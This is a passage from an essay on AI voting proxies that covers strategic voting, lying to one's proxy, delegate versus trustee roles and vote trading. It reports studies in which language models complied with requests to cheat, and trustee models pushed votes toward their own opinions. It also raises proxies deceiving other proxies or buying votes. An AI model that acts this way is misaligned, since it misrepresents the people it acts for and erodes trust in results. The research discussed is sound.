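| X, W, Z, Y | Z, Y, W, X | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | Z |
| W, X, Y, Z | Z, Y, W, X | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | W |

Each time a proxy changes its ballot, it gets the best result it can at that point. In the last row W wins, which is the second owner's worst result, so that owner's proxy goes back to its sincere ballot and the cycle starts again. Every option wins once in each cycle. Whoever chooses when the system stops therefore determines the winner, since Y would win after 1,000 changes and X would win after 1,001.

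Lev and Rosenschein proved that Borda elections can cycle under any tie-breaking rule. They also showed that best replies always settle under the veto rule, where each voter rejects one option and the option with the fewest rejections wins, if a fixed order breaks ties. Best replies may never settle when voters approve a fixed number of options, such as two out of five. In *On the Convergence of Iterative Voting*, Obraztsova, Markakis and colleagues note that the same is true of most of the common voting rules, so they look for natural limits on voters' moves that would guarantee an end.

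### When the result is an average

When every proxy votes strategically, the result can be harmless if voters are choosing an amount and the system averages their ballots. Suppose three owners are deciding what percentage of an AI's research effort should go to medicine. Their ideals are 25, 40 and 70, and each wants the result as close to their own ideal as possible. Sincere ballots would average 45, but the proxy of the owner who wants 70 could raise the average to 55 by submitting 100.

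LeGrand, Roden and Cytron, in *Nonmanipulable collective decision-making for games*, use these numbers to explain to video-game designers what happens when everyone exaggerates. With n voters, if rᵢ is voter i's ideal, that voter's best ballot is

vᵢ = min(max(n × rᵢ − the sum of the other ballots, 0), 100).

The subtraction gives the ballot that would bring the average exactly to the voter's ideal, and the minimum and maximum keep it between 0 and 100. Start with every ballot at 0 and let the proxies move in turn, beginning with the highest ideal:

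| Owner's ideal | Ballot needed to reach it | Ballot submitted | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 3 × 70 − 0 = 210 | 100 | 33.3 |
| 40 | 3 × 40 − 100 = 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 25 | 3 × 25 − 120 = −45 | 0 | 40 |

The proxies stop at ballots of 0, 20 and 100. The owner who wants 25 would like a lower result and the owner who wants 70 a higher one, but their proxies are already casting the lowest and highest ballots allowed. The third owner gets exactly the result they wanted.

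LeGrand and Cytron, in *Approval-rating systems that never reward insincerity*, prove that such a resting point always exists and that its average is unique. When the ballots have settled at an average of x, every owner who wants more than x must have a ballot of 100, and every owner who wants less must have a ballot of 0. It follows that

share of owners who want more than x ≤ x ≤ share of owners who want x or more.

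An average of 40 passes this test, because one third of the owners want more than 40 and two thirds want at least 40. The sincere average of 45 fails, because only a third want 45 or more. Only one average can pass, because two would lead to a contradiction. The higher average would be no greater than the share of owners who want at least that much. Those owners all want more than the lower average, and the share who want more than the lower average is no greater than the lower average itself. The higher average would then be no greater than the lower one, which is impossible.

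The same condition describes a median. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin showed how to build strategyproof rules for single-peaked preferences like these by adding fixed "phantom" ballots to the real ones and taking the median. For three voters, strategic averaging gives the same result as this method with phantoms at 33⅓ and 66⅔. The five values in order are 25, 33⅓, 40, 66⅔ and 70, so the median is 40. With n voters, the n − 1 phantoms are at 100/n, 200/n and so on. If the ideals were 10, 20 and 90, the median would be the phantom at 33⅓, and the proxies would reach the same figure with ballots of 0, 0 and 100.

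The phantoms show why nobody gains by lying to a proxy. If the owner who wants 25 claims to want 0, the middle value doesn't move, and the proxy was already casting a ballot of 0. To change the result, that owner would have to claim more than 40, which could only raise it. The owner who wants 70 can change the result only by claiming less than 40, which would lower it.

A plain median of the owners' ideals, without phantoms, can ignore almost half of them. If three people want 0 and two want 100, the median is 0. Strategic averaging gives 40, the same as the sincere average, and LeGrand and Cytron consider this a better consensus. The compromise depends on limiting ballots to the range from 0 to 100. If proxies could vote far enough below 0 and above 100, strategic averaging would produce the plain median.

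Honesty is no longer always best when owners divide a budget among three or more uses. LeGrand and colleagues give an example with two voters that can be applied to medicine, energy and farming. One owner wants a split of 50, 50 and 0 per cent, and the other wants 25, 25 and 50. Strategic proxies settle on 25, 25 and 50, which is what the second owner wanted. If the first owner claims to want 20, 60 and 20, the result becomes 12.5, 50 and 37.5. Energy and farming are now closer to what the first owner wants, but medicine is further away. The straight-line distance from the first owner's ideal falls from about 61 points to 53.

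LeGrand and colleagues measured how often lying helps a voter by simulating a million elections for each of 20 combinations of voters and uses. In each election, one voter replaced an honest report with a random one. The lie brought the result closer to that voter's ideal in 2 to 7 per cent of cases, depending on the combination. Whenever it improved one part of the budget, it made another part worse, so the lies helped only voters who would accept that trade-off. A voter who chose lies carefully would presumably succeed more often.

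### Lying to one's own proxy

Declared-strategy voting rests on the revelation principle from economics. If every participant in a procedure has a strategy that is best whatever the others do, a machine can collect their preferences and play those strategies for them. Nobody can gain by lying to the machine, because a lie would only make it play a strategy suited to different preferences.

In most elections, however, a voter's best ballot depends on the other ballots. If an owner lies to their proxy, it casts a different ballot, and the other proxies may change theirs in response. The owner may prefer the result, so the simple form of the principle doesn't guarantee that honesty is best. LeGrand and Cytron had to prove separately that an owner never gains by lying under averaging. A weaker form of the principle covers voters who choose their ballots from shared beliefs about one another,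 without seeing the actual ballots. In that case, honesty is best for each voter as long as all the others are honest too.

Together, the proxies and the voting rule turn owners' stated preferences into a winner, so they amount to a new voting rule. LeGrand's dissertation shows that a plurality election with strategic proxies can produce the same winner as instant-runoff voting. The election runs in rounds. After each round, every proxy votes again, choosing its owner's favourite among the options that just received votes, except the one with the fewest. This eliminates options one by one, as instant-runoff voting does. Whoever chooses the proxies' strategy therefore has a say in which voting rule the public actually uses.

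The combination is itself a voting rule, so wherever the conditions of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem hold, some owner can sometimes gain by misinforming their own proxy. LeGrand draws this conclusion about declared-strategy voting in general. Meir and colleagues reach it for a version of plurality in which a central computer makes everyone's best replies in a fixed order. They point out that a voter who reports false preferences can make the process settle on a different outcome that the voter likes better.

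Nadia could do this in a courtyard of ten households. Four want the playground, three including Nadia want the garden, and three want the shed. The garden and shed supporters all like the playground least and would accept each other's choice. If everyone votes sincerely, the playground gets four marks and the others get three each. Suppose the computer processes Nadia first and the shed supporters next. If she reported her preferences honestly, her proxy marks the shed, which ties it with the playground. The next garden supporter's proxy then marks the shed too, and the shed wins.

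Suppose instead that Nadia tells her proxy she likes the shed least, so it stays with the garden. The next proxy, which belongs to a shed supporter, marks the garden to force a tie. A second shed supporter's proxy does the same, and the garden wins. Because Nadia hid her willingness to compromise, the shed supporters compromised instead.

The lie works only because a shed supporter's proxy moves next. If another garden supporter's proxy moved before the shed supporters' proxies, it would mark the shed. Nadia's misinformed proxy would then mark the playground to keep the shed from winning. The shed and the playground would end with five votes each, and Nadia would face a coin toss instead of being sure of her second choice. LeGrand suggests that a random order might therefore discourage lying. A fixed order gives power to whoever sets it, and Meir and colleagues leave open whether an organiser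 could arrange the voters to elect a particular option.

A random order wouldn't help if all six garden and shed supporters told their proxies the same lie Nadia told hers. No proxy would have a reason to compromise, so the playground would win with four votes out of ten. The other six owners would get their last choice, even though every proxy had followed its instructions.

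## Whether a proxy should vote sincerely or strategically, and who decides

The simplest argument for strategic proxies is that a proxy owes loyalty to its voter. If Nadia's proxy marks the garden when it knows the other households are split four to four, it gives up a certain win for the shed. Lavi compares a proxy to a hired lawyer, and few clients would forgive a lawyer who saw how to win the case and said nothing.

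But lawyers may not lie to the court, and clients can forbid tactics they find shabby. Loyalty alone therefore can't settle whether a proxy should vote strategically, because it doesn't determine whether a strategic ballot is a kind of lie or whether the owner wants the proxy to cast one.

### Honesty and the meaning of a result

When critics pointed out that voters could exploit the Borda count, Borda replied that he had intended it only for honest men. *In Praise of Manipulation* (Dowding and van Hees, 2006) calls this the sincerity argument and argues that it fails against many strategic ballots. In the 2000 US presidential election, some supporters of Ralph Nader voted for Al Gore because they thought Nader couldn't win and they preferred Gore to George W. Bush. Gore's victory was the result they most wanted among those they thought possible. The paper compares these voters to a shopper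 who buys beer because champagne is too expensive, which doesn't make the shopper insincere.

Nadia's mark for the shed is strategic in the same innocent way, and Dowding and van Hees argue that plurality voting allows only this kind of strategic vote. The Borda count also allows a less innocent kind. The A supporter's proxy that submitted A, C, D, B gave extra points to C and D purely to hurt B, though its owner didn't want C or D to win. The charge of dishonesty is more plausible in that case, so its strength depends partly on the voting rule.

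Under approval voting, an instruction to vote sincerely may not determine a single ballot. *Heuristic Strategies in Uncertain Approval Voting Environments* (2019) gives the usual definition: a ballot is sincere if the voter prefers every approved option to every option left out. Nadia could sincerely approve the garden alone or both the garden and the shed. If the other eight households each approve only their favourite, approving both makes the shed win, while approving only the garden leaves the result to a coin toss. A proxy told only to vote sincerely would still have to choose between these ballots, presumably by looking at the other votes.

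Another objection is that strategic voting limits what people can learn from the result. Charles Dodgson, the mathematician better known as Lewis Carroll, complained that strategic voters turn an election into "a game of skill" (quoted in Pacuit 2012, *PHIL 308S*). According to Dowding and van Hees, the political scientist William Riker went further, arguing that no result can be said to express the people's will, because every voting rule is open to manipulation and nobody can be sure that a given result is free of it.

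This worry would matter in practice if a superintelligence obeyed the public, because it might use votes as evidence of what people want in related cases. In the Borda election where all five proxies voted strategically, an AI that treated the totals as a measure of opinion would conclude that C was popular, even though every owner preferred both A and B to C. The system could collect owners' true preferences separately and use the strategic ballots only to decide the vote. But once the AI acted on those separate reports, owners would have a reason to distort them too.

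In his doctoral thesis, Mark Satterthwaite listed five objections to strategic voting that don't depend on honesty: inequality, inefficiency, the concealment of voters' preferences, the concealment of representatives' preferences, and randomness in the result. Dowding and van Hees reply that the real problem is unequal information. They also think strategic voting has a benefit, because it gives citizens a reason to understand the voting procedure, learn about each other and take part in politics. This defence applies poorly to proxies, because the owner learns nothing when software studies the procedure and the other voters.

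### When other proxies vote strategically

Cranor hoped that automated strategy would make voters more equal, which is a good argument for it as long as some people vote strategically anyway. Voters would also be equal if everyone voted sincerely, but nobody can stop a skilled voter from filling in a ballot strategically by hand. A sincere proxy would then put its owner at a disadvantage.

Voting sincerely puts a single owner at only a tiny disadvantage in a large election, but it can decide the result when a large group does it. In the city-wide vote with 45 per cent for the playground, 30 for the shed and 25 for the garden, the shed wins if more than 60 per cent of the garden supporters switch to it. If fewer do, the playground wins against the wishes of 55 per cent of voters.

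The disarmament argument also assumes that matching the other side's strategy restores a fair result. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) mentions the claim that strategic voting wouldn't matter if all sides did it equally. The Borda election is a counterexample, since everyone strategised and was worse off as a result. A manipulation that works for one voter may also fail when like-minded voters all attempt it at once, as *Is it ever safe to vote strategically?* (2013) notes.

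*Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* also describes how people might lose trust in a voting system. In its scenario, a magazine reports that strategic Borda ballots probably defeated a respectable candidate. More voters copy the trick, more articles follow, and people eventually conclude that the whole system is corrupt. This is conjecture, but proxies could speed up the process, since one software update could spread the trick to millions of them.

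Yet results sometimes improve when everyone votes strategically. Dowding and van Hees cite work by Nicholas Miller on legislatures that vote proposals up or down in sequence. If all members vote strategically, they can get results they all prefer to those of naive voting. *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (2023) also finds a benefit when the better option depends on facts that nobody knows for certain. In its model, a sincere voter votes as if deciding alone.

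For example, suppose everyone wants to approve a new reactor only if it is safe, considers approving an unsafe one as bad as rejecting a safe one, and starts out 80 per cent confident that it is safe. Each proxy then gets a private report that is right 60 per cent of the time. A proxy with an unfavourable report is still about 73 per cent confident, so if it votes sincerely, as if deciding alone, it votes yes. If every proxy does this, the city approves the reactor even when most of the reports are unfavourable. A strategic proxy takes into account that its vote matters only when the others are evenly divided, and what it could infer about their reports from such a division. In the model, strategic voting always reaches the decision that an informed majority would make, while sincere voting can fail to.

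Majority voting between two options is strategyproof when voters know which option they prefer, but here they don't. Many questions put to the owners of a superintelligence would involve the same uncertainty. The proxies could pool their reports before voting, which would remove most of the need to vote strategically.

The effects of strategic voting vary so much with the voting rule and the question that a general ban on it would be hard to justify, as would a general duty to practise it. *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* (2022) recommends judging strategic voting by its effect on social welfare. It also objects to the theorists' term "manipulation", which suggests fraud, when strategic voters are typically trying not to waste a vote.

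### Delegates and trustees

People have long debated how much a human representative may decide for constituents, and the same question applies to a proxy and its owner. A delegate acts as the constituents would act themselves, while a trustee does what the trustee thinks best for them. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a representative who gave up his judgement for their opinion would betray them.

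A delegate proxy, like Hidalgo's digital twin, would vote strategically only if its owner would have. A trustee proxy might vote strategically for an owner who has never thought about strategy. It might also refuse an owner's request to vote strategically, because it expects everyone to suffer if all proxies do the same. Like the better-informed shareholder representatives, it could also have no strategic purpose and still vote for something its owner opposes.

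In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how far the delegate and trustee roles diverge. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans. Four language models then voted on behalf of these people on contested proposals, such as raising the minimum wage, and on five questions where experts largely agree, such as vaccination. In the delegate role, a model predicted how the person would vote. In the trustee role, it scored from 0 to 100 how well the person would fare after a yes and after a no, and a formula turned the scores into a vote.

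One version of the formula uses scores for six consecutive five-year periods. If uₜ is the score for period t, counting from 0, the total for each answer is

U = Σₜ αᵗ uₜ.

The proxy votes yes if yes has the higher total. The weight α runs from 0 to 1, and a lower α makes the distant future count for less. Suppose that over six periods yes scores 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, while no scores 60 each time. With α at 1, yes wins by 390 to 360. With α at 0.5, no wins by about 118 to 97. So whoever sets α can reverse the vote without changing any prediction about the owner's life.

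Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own opinion, with no biography attached. On the contested proposals, the votes agreed with that opinion more often when the model acted as a trustee concerned with the long term:

| Model | Agreement as delegate | Agreement as trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

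Support for more immigration, averaged over the models, rose from 59 to 92 per cent. The shift varied widely between groups. Agreement with the models' opinions on contested proposals rose from 19 to nearly 62 per cent among Republican profiles but fell slightly among Democrats, from 92 to 86. Agreement rose from 54 to 76 per cent among people earning under $50,000, but only from 73 to 78 among those earning over $100,000.

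On the questions with an expert consensus, the trustee role usually brought votes closer to the experts' view. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100. But the models' own opinions matched the experts' on all these questions, so the experiment can't show whether the trustees reasoned better about the owner's interests or just moved towards the model's opinions. The voters were also imaginary, so nobody could ask them whether they felt well served. The results still give owners good reason to be wary of a trustee on contested questions, particularly if their politics differ from the model's.

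### What owners ask for

An owner who wants a strategic proxy could spell out the tactics or just say "get me the best result". Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) found in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* that such a difference in wording can matter a great deal when people are tempted to cheat.

In the first study, 597 participants rolled a die in private ten times. They earned one cent for each point they reported, so reporting a six after rolling a two earned them four extra cents. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three delegated the reports to a machine. The rule-based group told the machine which number to report for each roll. Another group chose one of three sets of example reports to train it on, and the last group set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second study let 801 people choose whether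 to delegate, and the results were very similar.

| Way of reporting | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reporting in person | 95% |
| Giving the machine explicit rules | about 75% |
| Choosing training examples | about 50% |
| Setting a goal on a dial | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues argue that the pattern arises because writing "report a six when I roll a two" forces people to see themselves as cheats, while turning a dial towards profit leaves the dishonest details to the machine. The lowest figure is hard to interpret because only one of the dial's seven settings, the accuracy end, counted as honest. People who set it at random would have been honest about 14 per cent of the time. The main findings still held when the researchers analysed the size of the reported rolls instead.

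When 390 other participants wrote instructions in their own words, only about a quarter said they had asked for any cheating. Participants asked for about as much cheating from machines as from people. About half of the human agents who received a request for full cheating refused it, even though they were paid to comply, while GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all since superseded, overwhelmingly complied. Explicit prohibitions aimed at the specific task reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

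*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperative behaviour when people delegate in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss.

The die-roll results suggest that the settings menu could change what owners request. Somebody who would balk at writing "rank my second choice last" might readily turn a dial towards "best result", although nobody has tested this with votes. The results don't show that an owner who asks for the best result is doing anything wrong, or feels guilt that vague wording would relieve. Misreporting a die roll for money is lying, whereas a strategic ballot breaks no rule in most elections.

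The order to pursue the best result also covers more than ballots. A proxy following it might deceive other proxies about its owner's plans or offer money for votes, and the comparison with cheating fits those acts well. An owner who wants a strategic ballot and nothing worse should say so, and the proxy's maker should not treat a general goal as permission for deception or vote-buying.

### What owners tell their proxies

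A proxy can follow its owner's wishes only as far as it knows them, and telling it takes effort. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model two people who each decide how much to reveal to an AI representative. The AI starts from a prior, μ, which is its guess about people in general. If a person's true preference is θ and they reveal a share α of the relevant information, the AI on average learns

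θ′ = λ(α)θ + [1 − λ(α)]μ.

The weight λ rises from 0, when the person reveals nothing, to 1, when they reveal everything. The group's decision, D, is the average of the two learned preferences. Each person tries to minimise a loss,

L = (θ − D)² + c(α),

where c is the cost of revealing information. That cost rises ever more steeply and becomes infinite at full disclosure, so nobody tells the AI everything.

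Suppose two neighbours are deciding how many trees to plant, and the AI's prior is five. The functions that Chen and colleagues use in their simulations, λ = α and c = −ln(1 − α), give these results:

| What the neighbours want | Share each reveals | Trees planted | Average of true wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 | 67% | 7 | 8 |
| 8 and 2 | 89% | 5 | 5 |

The neighbours who agree get a result that neither wants. Each relies on the other to pull the number up, so both reveal too little. Chen and colleagues call this free-riding. The opposed neighbours have to counter each other's influence, so they reveal more, and their errors cancel out.

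The model covers two people, takes an average instead of a vote, and lets owners withhold information but not lie. In larger groups, owners have less reason to disclose their preferences because each has less influence. With the same functions, if 18 or more neighbours all wanted eight trees, none would gain enough to justify telling their proxy anything, and they would get the five trees the AI assumes by default. Disclosure would be more worthwhile if the proxy learned from emails or used what it learned in thousands of later votes. Otherwise, a nominally sincere ballot would mostly reflect the AI's prior, which its maker determines.

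### Who chooses the setting

Grandi's "strategic voting" button leaves the decision to the owner, whose vote it is, and allows for people's different views about honesty. But many owners will never look at the button, just as few of Vanguard's investors chose a voting policy, so the provider will decide for them by setting the default.

The provider's choice affects the result far more than any one owner's. If one company served 70 per cent of the garden supporters in the city-wide vote and they all kept its default, a strategic default would elect the shed. With a sincere default, the playground would win even if every other garden supporter voted strategically. The company would have chosen the winner without misrepresenting anyone's preferences. It might also favour strategic voting simply because a promise of better results attracts customers. Fulay and colleagues are similarly concerned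 that trustee models could concentrate decision-making power in providers' hands, and they want any such role made explicit to users. Strategic voting should be made explicit too, because owners who never read the default haven't authorised the ballot in the way they would have by answering a plain question about it.

An electoral authority also has a claim to decide whether proxies vote sincerely, because the benefits of sincerity are mostly collective. If trustworthy vote totals are valuable, everyone benefits from them, but an owner who gives up a strategic advantage bears that loss alone. Only a common rule can assure owners that others will give up theirs too.

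Enforcing the rule would be difficult, because a ballot doesn't reveal the motive behind it. Holbo (2016), in *The Ethics of Non-strategic Voting (That Looks Like Strategic Voting)*, quotes an account of the 2008 primaries in Texas, where voters at one polling place asked for both parties' ballots. Many wanted to vote for John McCain in the Republican primary and Hillary Clinton in the Democratic one. Some of them wanted a contest between those two, but officials might have suspected them of trying to give one party a weak candidate.

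A sincerity rule is somewhat easier to enforce on proxies than on human voters, since inspectors can examine a proxy's instructions but not a voter's mind. Owners could still evade the rule by lying to their proxies or voting by hand. If the authority required sincerity only from proxies, it would penalise the people who depend on them, who may be the people automated strategy was meant to help. A sincerity rule is therefore easiest to defend where everyone votes by proxy and sincere voting produces better results. Elsewhere, informed owners should decide whether their proxies vote sincerely or strategically.

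### Keeping language models out of formal decisions

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue that large language models should not be used in formal democratic decisions, even if they become good at predicting what people want. This would rule out both sincere and strategic voting by proxies. They would rather use the models to help citizens find information and hold the powerful to account.

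They also argue that people accept defeat more readily when they can see and check how the vote produced the result, and that nobody can inspect a language model's reasoning in that way. This objection is strongest against a model that blends everyone's opinions into a single decision. If each proxy casts one ballot and officials count the ballots by ordinary majority rule, the count remains as open as before, and human voters' reasoning is already hidden.

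Losers might still suspect that the winners' proxies had misrepresented their owners. Owners could guard against such misrepresentation by checking their own ballots, which is easier when proxies vote sincerely. If Nadia's proxy is supposed to vote sincerely and marks the shed, she knows at once that something is wrong. With a strategic proxy, she would have to check its estimate of everyone else's votes to tell a strategic ballot from a mistake.

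Lazar and Manuali also value participation for its own sake, and nobody can develop civic virtue by delegating politics to software. Defenders of proxies can reply that where turnout is as low as in Madrid's online vote, a proxy's vote would usually replace an abstention. Owners could also vote themselves on the questions they care about. The reply is weaker if people who now vote stop doing so because they have proxies.

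The hardest thing to replace is the change of mind that can come from meeting opponents. A proxy trained on an old survey treats its owner's preferences as fixed. Lazar and Manuali accept that repeated consultation could solve this, but they think citizens gain something from engaging with each other directly that their proxies' exchanges can't provide. They also doubt that proxies would be as intellectually diverse as the people they represent, which matters if a crowd's good judgement depends on its members making different mistakes.

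Their position is less absolute than their conclusion suggests. They acknowledge that politicians often represent voters poorly, that faithful AI representatives could offer some benefits of direct democracy with little effort from citizens, and that the experiment is worth running. They don't consider a public that has to direct a superintelligence through a constant stream of decisions. Citizens couldn't vote on all of those in person, so without proxies, officials or the superintelligence itself would make most of them, and either option would raise many of the same objections.

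## Trading votes across issues

One strategic ballot seldom changes a result, but a proxy that can talk to other proxies can trade votes across issues, as Nadia's could with the stairwell and the shed. Legislators have long made such trades, called logrolling.

Majority voting gives voters a reason to trade votes because a ballot records which side a voter is on but not how much the voter cares. Suppose three owners, Ana, Ben and Carla, vote on two bills. The table shows what each owner gains or loses if a bill passes. If a bill fails, nothing changes.

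| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill 1 | +5 | −1 | −1 |
| Bill 2 | −1 | +5 | −1 |

If everyone votes sincerely, both bills fail by two votes to one. Ana's proxy starts with bill 1, which she badly wants and is losing. It then looks for an opponent of bill 1 who wants something in return. Ben opposes bill 1 only mildly and badly wants bill 2, which Ana opposes only mildly. The two proxies agree that Ana's proxy will vote for bill 2 and Ben's for bill 1, and both bills pass. Ana and Ben each gain 4, while Carla loses 2. If the numbers are comparable between people, the three owners are 6 better off in total.

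The trade works only because both votes are decisive. If bill 2 were failing by twenty votes, Ana's support would be worth nothing to Ben.

A deal that rests on promises is also easy to break. Carla's proxy could offer to vote for bill 1 if Ana's proxy votes against bill 2. Ana would then gain 5 instead of 4, and Carla would lose 1 instead of 2. Ben would now lose 1, so he could ask Carla to join him in voting down bill 1, which would take everyone back to 0. Ana and Ben could then make their original deal again. Two of the three owners prefer each new result to the one before, so no combination is a Condorcet winner.

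### When everybody trades

In the 1960s the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made vote trading central to their account of majority rule. They believed it let voters overcome the limitations of a simple majority vote, according to *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020). Riker and Brams answered in *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (1973) that each trade can benefit the people who make it while trading as a whole leaves everyone worse off.

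An example with three owners and six bills, two for each pair of owners, shows how this works. Each bill gives one member of its pair a gain of 3 and each of the other two owners a loss of 2.

| Pair | Bill | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 1 | +3 | −2 | −2 |
| Ana and Ben | 2 | −2 | +3 | −2 |
| Ana and Carla | 3 | +3 | −2 | −2 |
| Ana and Carla | 4 | −2 | −2 | +3 |
| Ben and Carla | 5 | −2 | +3 | −2 |
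| Ben and Carla | 6 | −2 | −2 | +3 |

With sincere voting, all six bills fail and everyone stays at 0. If Ana and Ben trade votes on bills 1 and 2, each gains 3 and loses 2, for a net gain of 1, and Carla loses 4. The other two pairs can make the same kind of deal. If all three pairs trade, each owner gains 1 from each of their own two trades, loses 4 from the third, and ends at −2.

Refusing to trade wouldn't have helped any of them. If Ana stays out while Ben and Carla trade, she ends at −4. Each trade she joins adds 1 to her total whatever the others do, so a proxy that judges each offer by its effect on its owner will accept every one.

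Riker and Brams used slightly different numbers. In their example, all six bills would pass without trading. The trades defeat all six, and each voter's payoff falls from 2 to 0. They concluded that occasional trading is probably good for society and that systematic trading may produce the paradox. Human voters have mostly traded only on occasion, but AI proxies could do it all the time.

### Where trading ends

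One trade often creates an opening for another, so trading might never end. Casella and Palfrey (2019), in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*, prove that some sequence of trades always leads to a point where nobody can gain by trading further. In their model, an odd number of voters decide several yes-or-no proposals, and how much a voter values one proposal doesn't depend on what happens to the others. A trade is a physical exchange of ballots, so nobody can back out alone. Voters accept a trade if it would give them a result they prefer in a vote held immediately afterward.

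Exchanging ballots removes the instability in the first example. Once Ben holds Ana's ballot on bill 2, he has two of the three votes, and Carla can no longer defeat the bill by tempting Ana to vote against it.

To show why trading tends to stop, Casella and Palfrey give each voter a score. If xᵏ is how strongly the voter cares about proposal k, and vᵏ is how many votes the voter holds on it, the score is

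σ = Σₖ xᵏ vᵏ.

Ana starts with a score of 5 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 6. After her trade with Ben, she holds two votes on bill 1 and none on bill 2, so her score is 10. Her maximum score is 18, which she would have if she held every vote. When only pairs trade, and they exchange no more votes than they need to change a result, scores can fall only a limited number of times. Because scores also have a maximum, they can't keep rising, so trading must end regardless of the order of the deals.

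Larger groups can trade in cycles. Casella and Palfrey give an example with seven voters and four proposals. Three voters support every proposal, and each of the other four gains 2 from one proposal and loses 1 from each of the rest. All the proposals pass at first, which leaves each of those four at −1. The four then trade votes to defeat every proposal, which brings each of them to 0. Two of them trade their votes back to revive their own proposals, which puts them at +1 and the other two at −2. The other two then do the same, which returns everyone to the starting point. However, if every possible trade has some chance of happening next, the voters will eventually leave any such cycle and stop trading.

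Whether trading ends at a good result depends on who can join a deal. A result is Pareto optimal if no other result would make somebody better off without making anybody worse off. If all the voters can join a single deal, trading can't end at a result they would all like to change, so it ends at a Pareto optimal one. When only pairs can trade, Ana, Ben and Carla can get stuck at −2 each.

Pareto optimality is a weak guarantee, however. Suppose Ana and Ben trade on bills 1 and 2 and then on bills 3 and 5, each also worth 3 to one of them. They gain 2 each, Carla loses 8, and trading stops. The three owners together have lost 4, but the result is still Pareto optimal, because any change that helped Carla would hurt Ana or Ben.

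Trading can also lead a committee away from a Condorcet winner. In an example from the same theory, five voters have these preferences on three bills, here called X, Y and Z:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill X | +4 | −7 | +1 | −1 | +4 |
| Bill Y | +1 | +1 | −4 | +4 | −1 |
| Bill Z | −3 | +4 | +2 | −2 | +2 |

Each bill has three supporters, and passing all three is the Condorcet winner. Three trades follow, each of which benefits both partners:

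| Trade | Bills that then pass | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X, Y, Z | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 5 |
| Voters 2 and 3, on X and Y | Z | −3 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Voters 4 and 5, on X and Y | X, Y, Z | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 5 |
| Voters 1 and 3, on Y and Z | X | 4 | −7 | 1 | −1 | 4 |

No further trade is possible, although voters 2, 4 and 5 prefer the original result. Voter 2 made the first deal and ends up worst off.

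The five voters in this example trade votes even though there is a Condorcet winner. That also counts against Koehler (1975), who claimed to prove in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox* that vote trading requires the same preferences as a majority cycle, like the one Carla set off with her counter-offer. If that were right, nobody would trade when there was a Condorcet winner.

If a Condorcet winner exists, it is the result of sincere voting on each issue, so the best that trading can do is return to that result. If trading has decided any bill against the wishes of its majority, that majority would prefer to reverse that decision and leave the rest alone. Casella and Palfrey prove that trading always returns to the Condorcet winner when there are only two proposals or only three voters.

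Unlike voter 2, a capable proxy might look several trades ahead, but this can make things worse. Casella and Macé describe a version in which voters trade only if they will prefer the final result to the one that stood when they traded. The first traders must then prefer the final result to the sincere one, so the voters can never trade back to the sincere result. Once trading starts, any Condorcet winner is lost. There may also be no point at which farsighted traders would stop.

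### How people trade in the laboratory

In *Trading Votes for Votes*, Casella and Palfrey (2017) had 85 Columbia University students trade votes in committees of five. Each student began with one vote on each of two or three issues and could see how much every member stood to earn. For two or three minutes, with extra time after each trade, students could post offers, such as a vote on one issue for a vote on another. When somebody accepted, the student who made the offer saw how the trade would affect the result and could still refuse. After trading ended, a computer cast each student's votes for the side that student preferred.

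The committees made 501 trades in 191 rounds. Depending on the set of preferences, 64 to 76 per cent of rounds ended with no pair able to gain from another trade. The trades were less orderly than the theory predicts. Only 17 to 26 per cent immediately benefited both partners, although random trading would have achieved just 1 to 3 per cent. More than 40 per cent changed neither partner's earnings.

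Many students collected spare votes on the issues they cared about most, perhaps as insurance against later deals. Those extra votes made majorities harder to overturn, and under every set of preferences the most common result was the one sincere voting would have given. The students weren't good at looking ahead. In committees with three issues, trades left the partners worse off by the end of the round more than twice as often as they left both better off.

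In that experiment, the software carried out every exchange. In *Logrolling affects the relative performance of alternative q-majority rules* (Charroin and Vanberg, 2024), people could instead make promises and break them. At Heidelberg University, 144 participants voted in groups of three on three projects at a time, for 18 rounds, with the groups reshuffled after each round. Half used majority rule, and the other half needed unanimity to pass a project. Everyone could see the others' payoffs and intended votes and message them in a chat box.

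Charroin and Vanberg compared the results with those of an algorithm in which each voter in turn makes the deal that pays them most, with no concern for outsiders. The comparison separates projects that would benefit the group as a whole from those that would harm it:

| Projects passed under majority rule | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Those with a net benefit to the group | 81% | 77% |
| Those with a net cost to the group | 67% | 36% |

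People therefore did much less damage than selfish, tireless traders would have done. Some may have been unwilling to harm the third person. Participants made about 45 per cent of the predicted deals that would have helped the group overall, but only 22 per cent of those that would have hurt it. But the more helpful deals also tended to benefit the partners more. Once the researchers controlled for the partners' gains, the effect on the group no longer helped to predict which deals took place.

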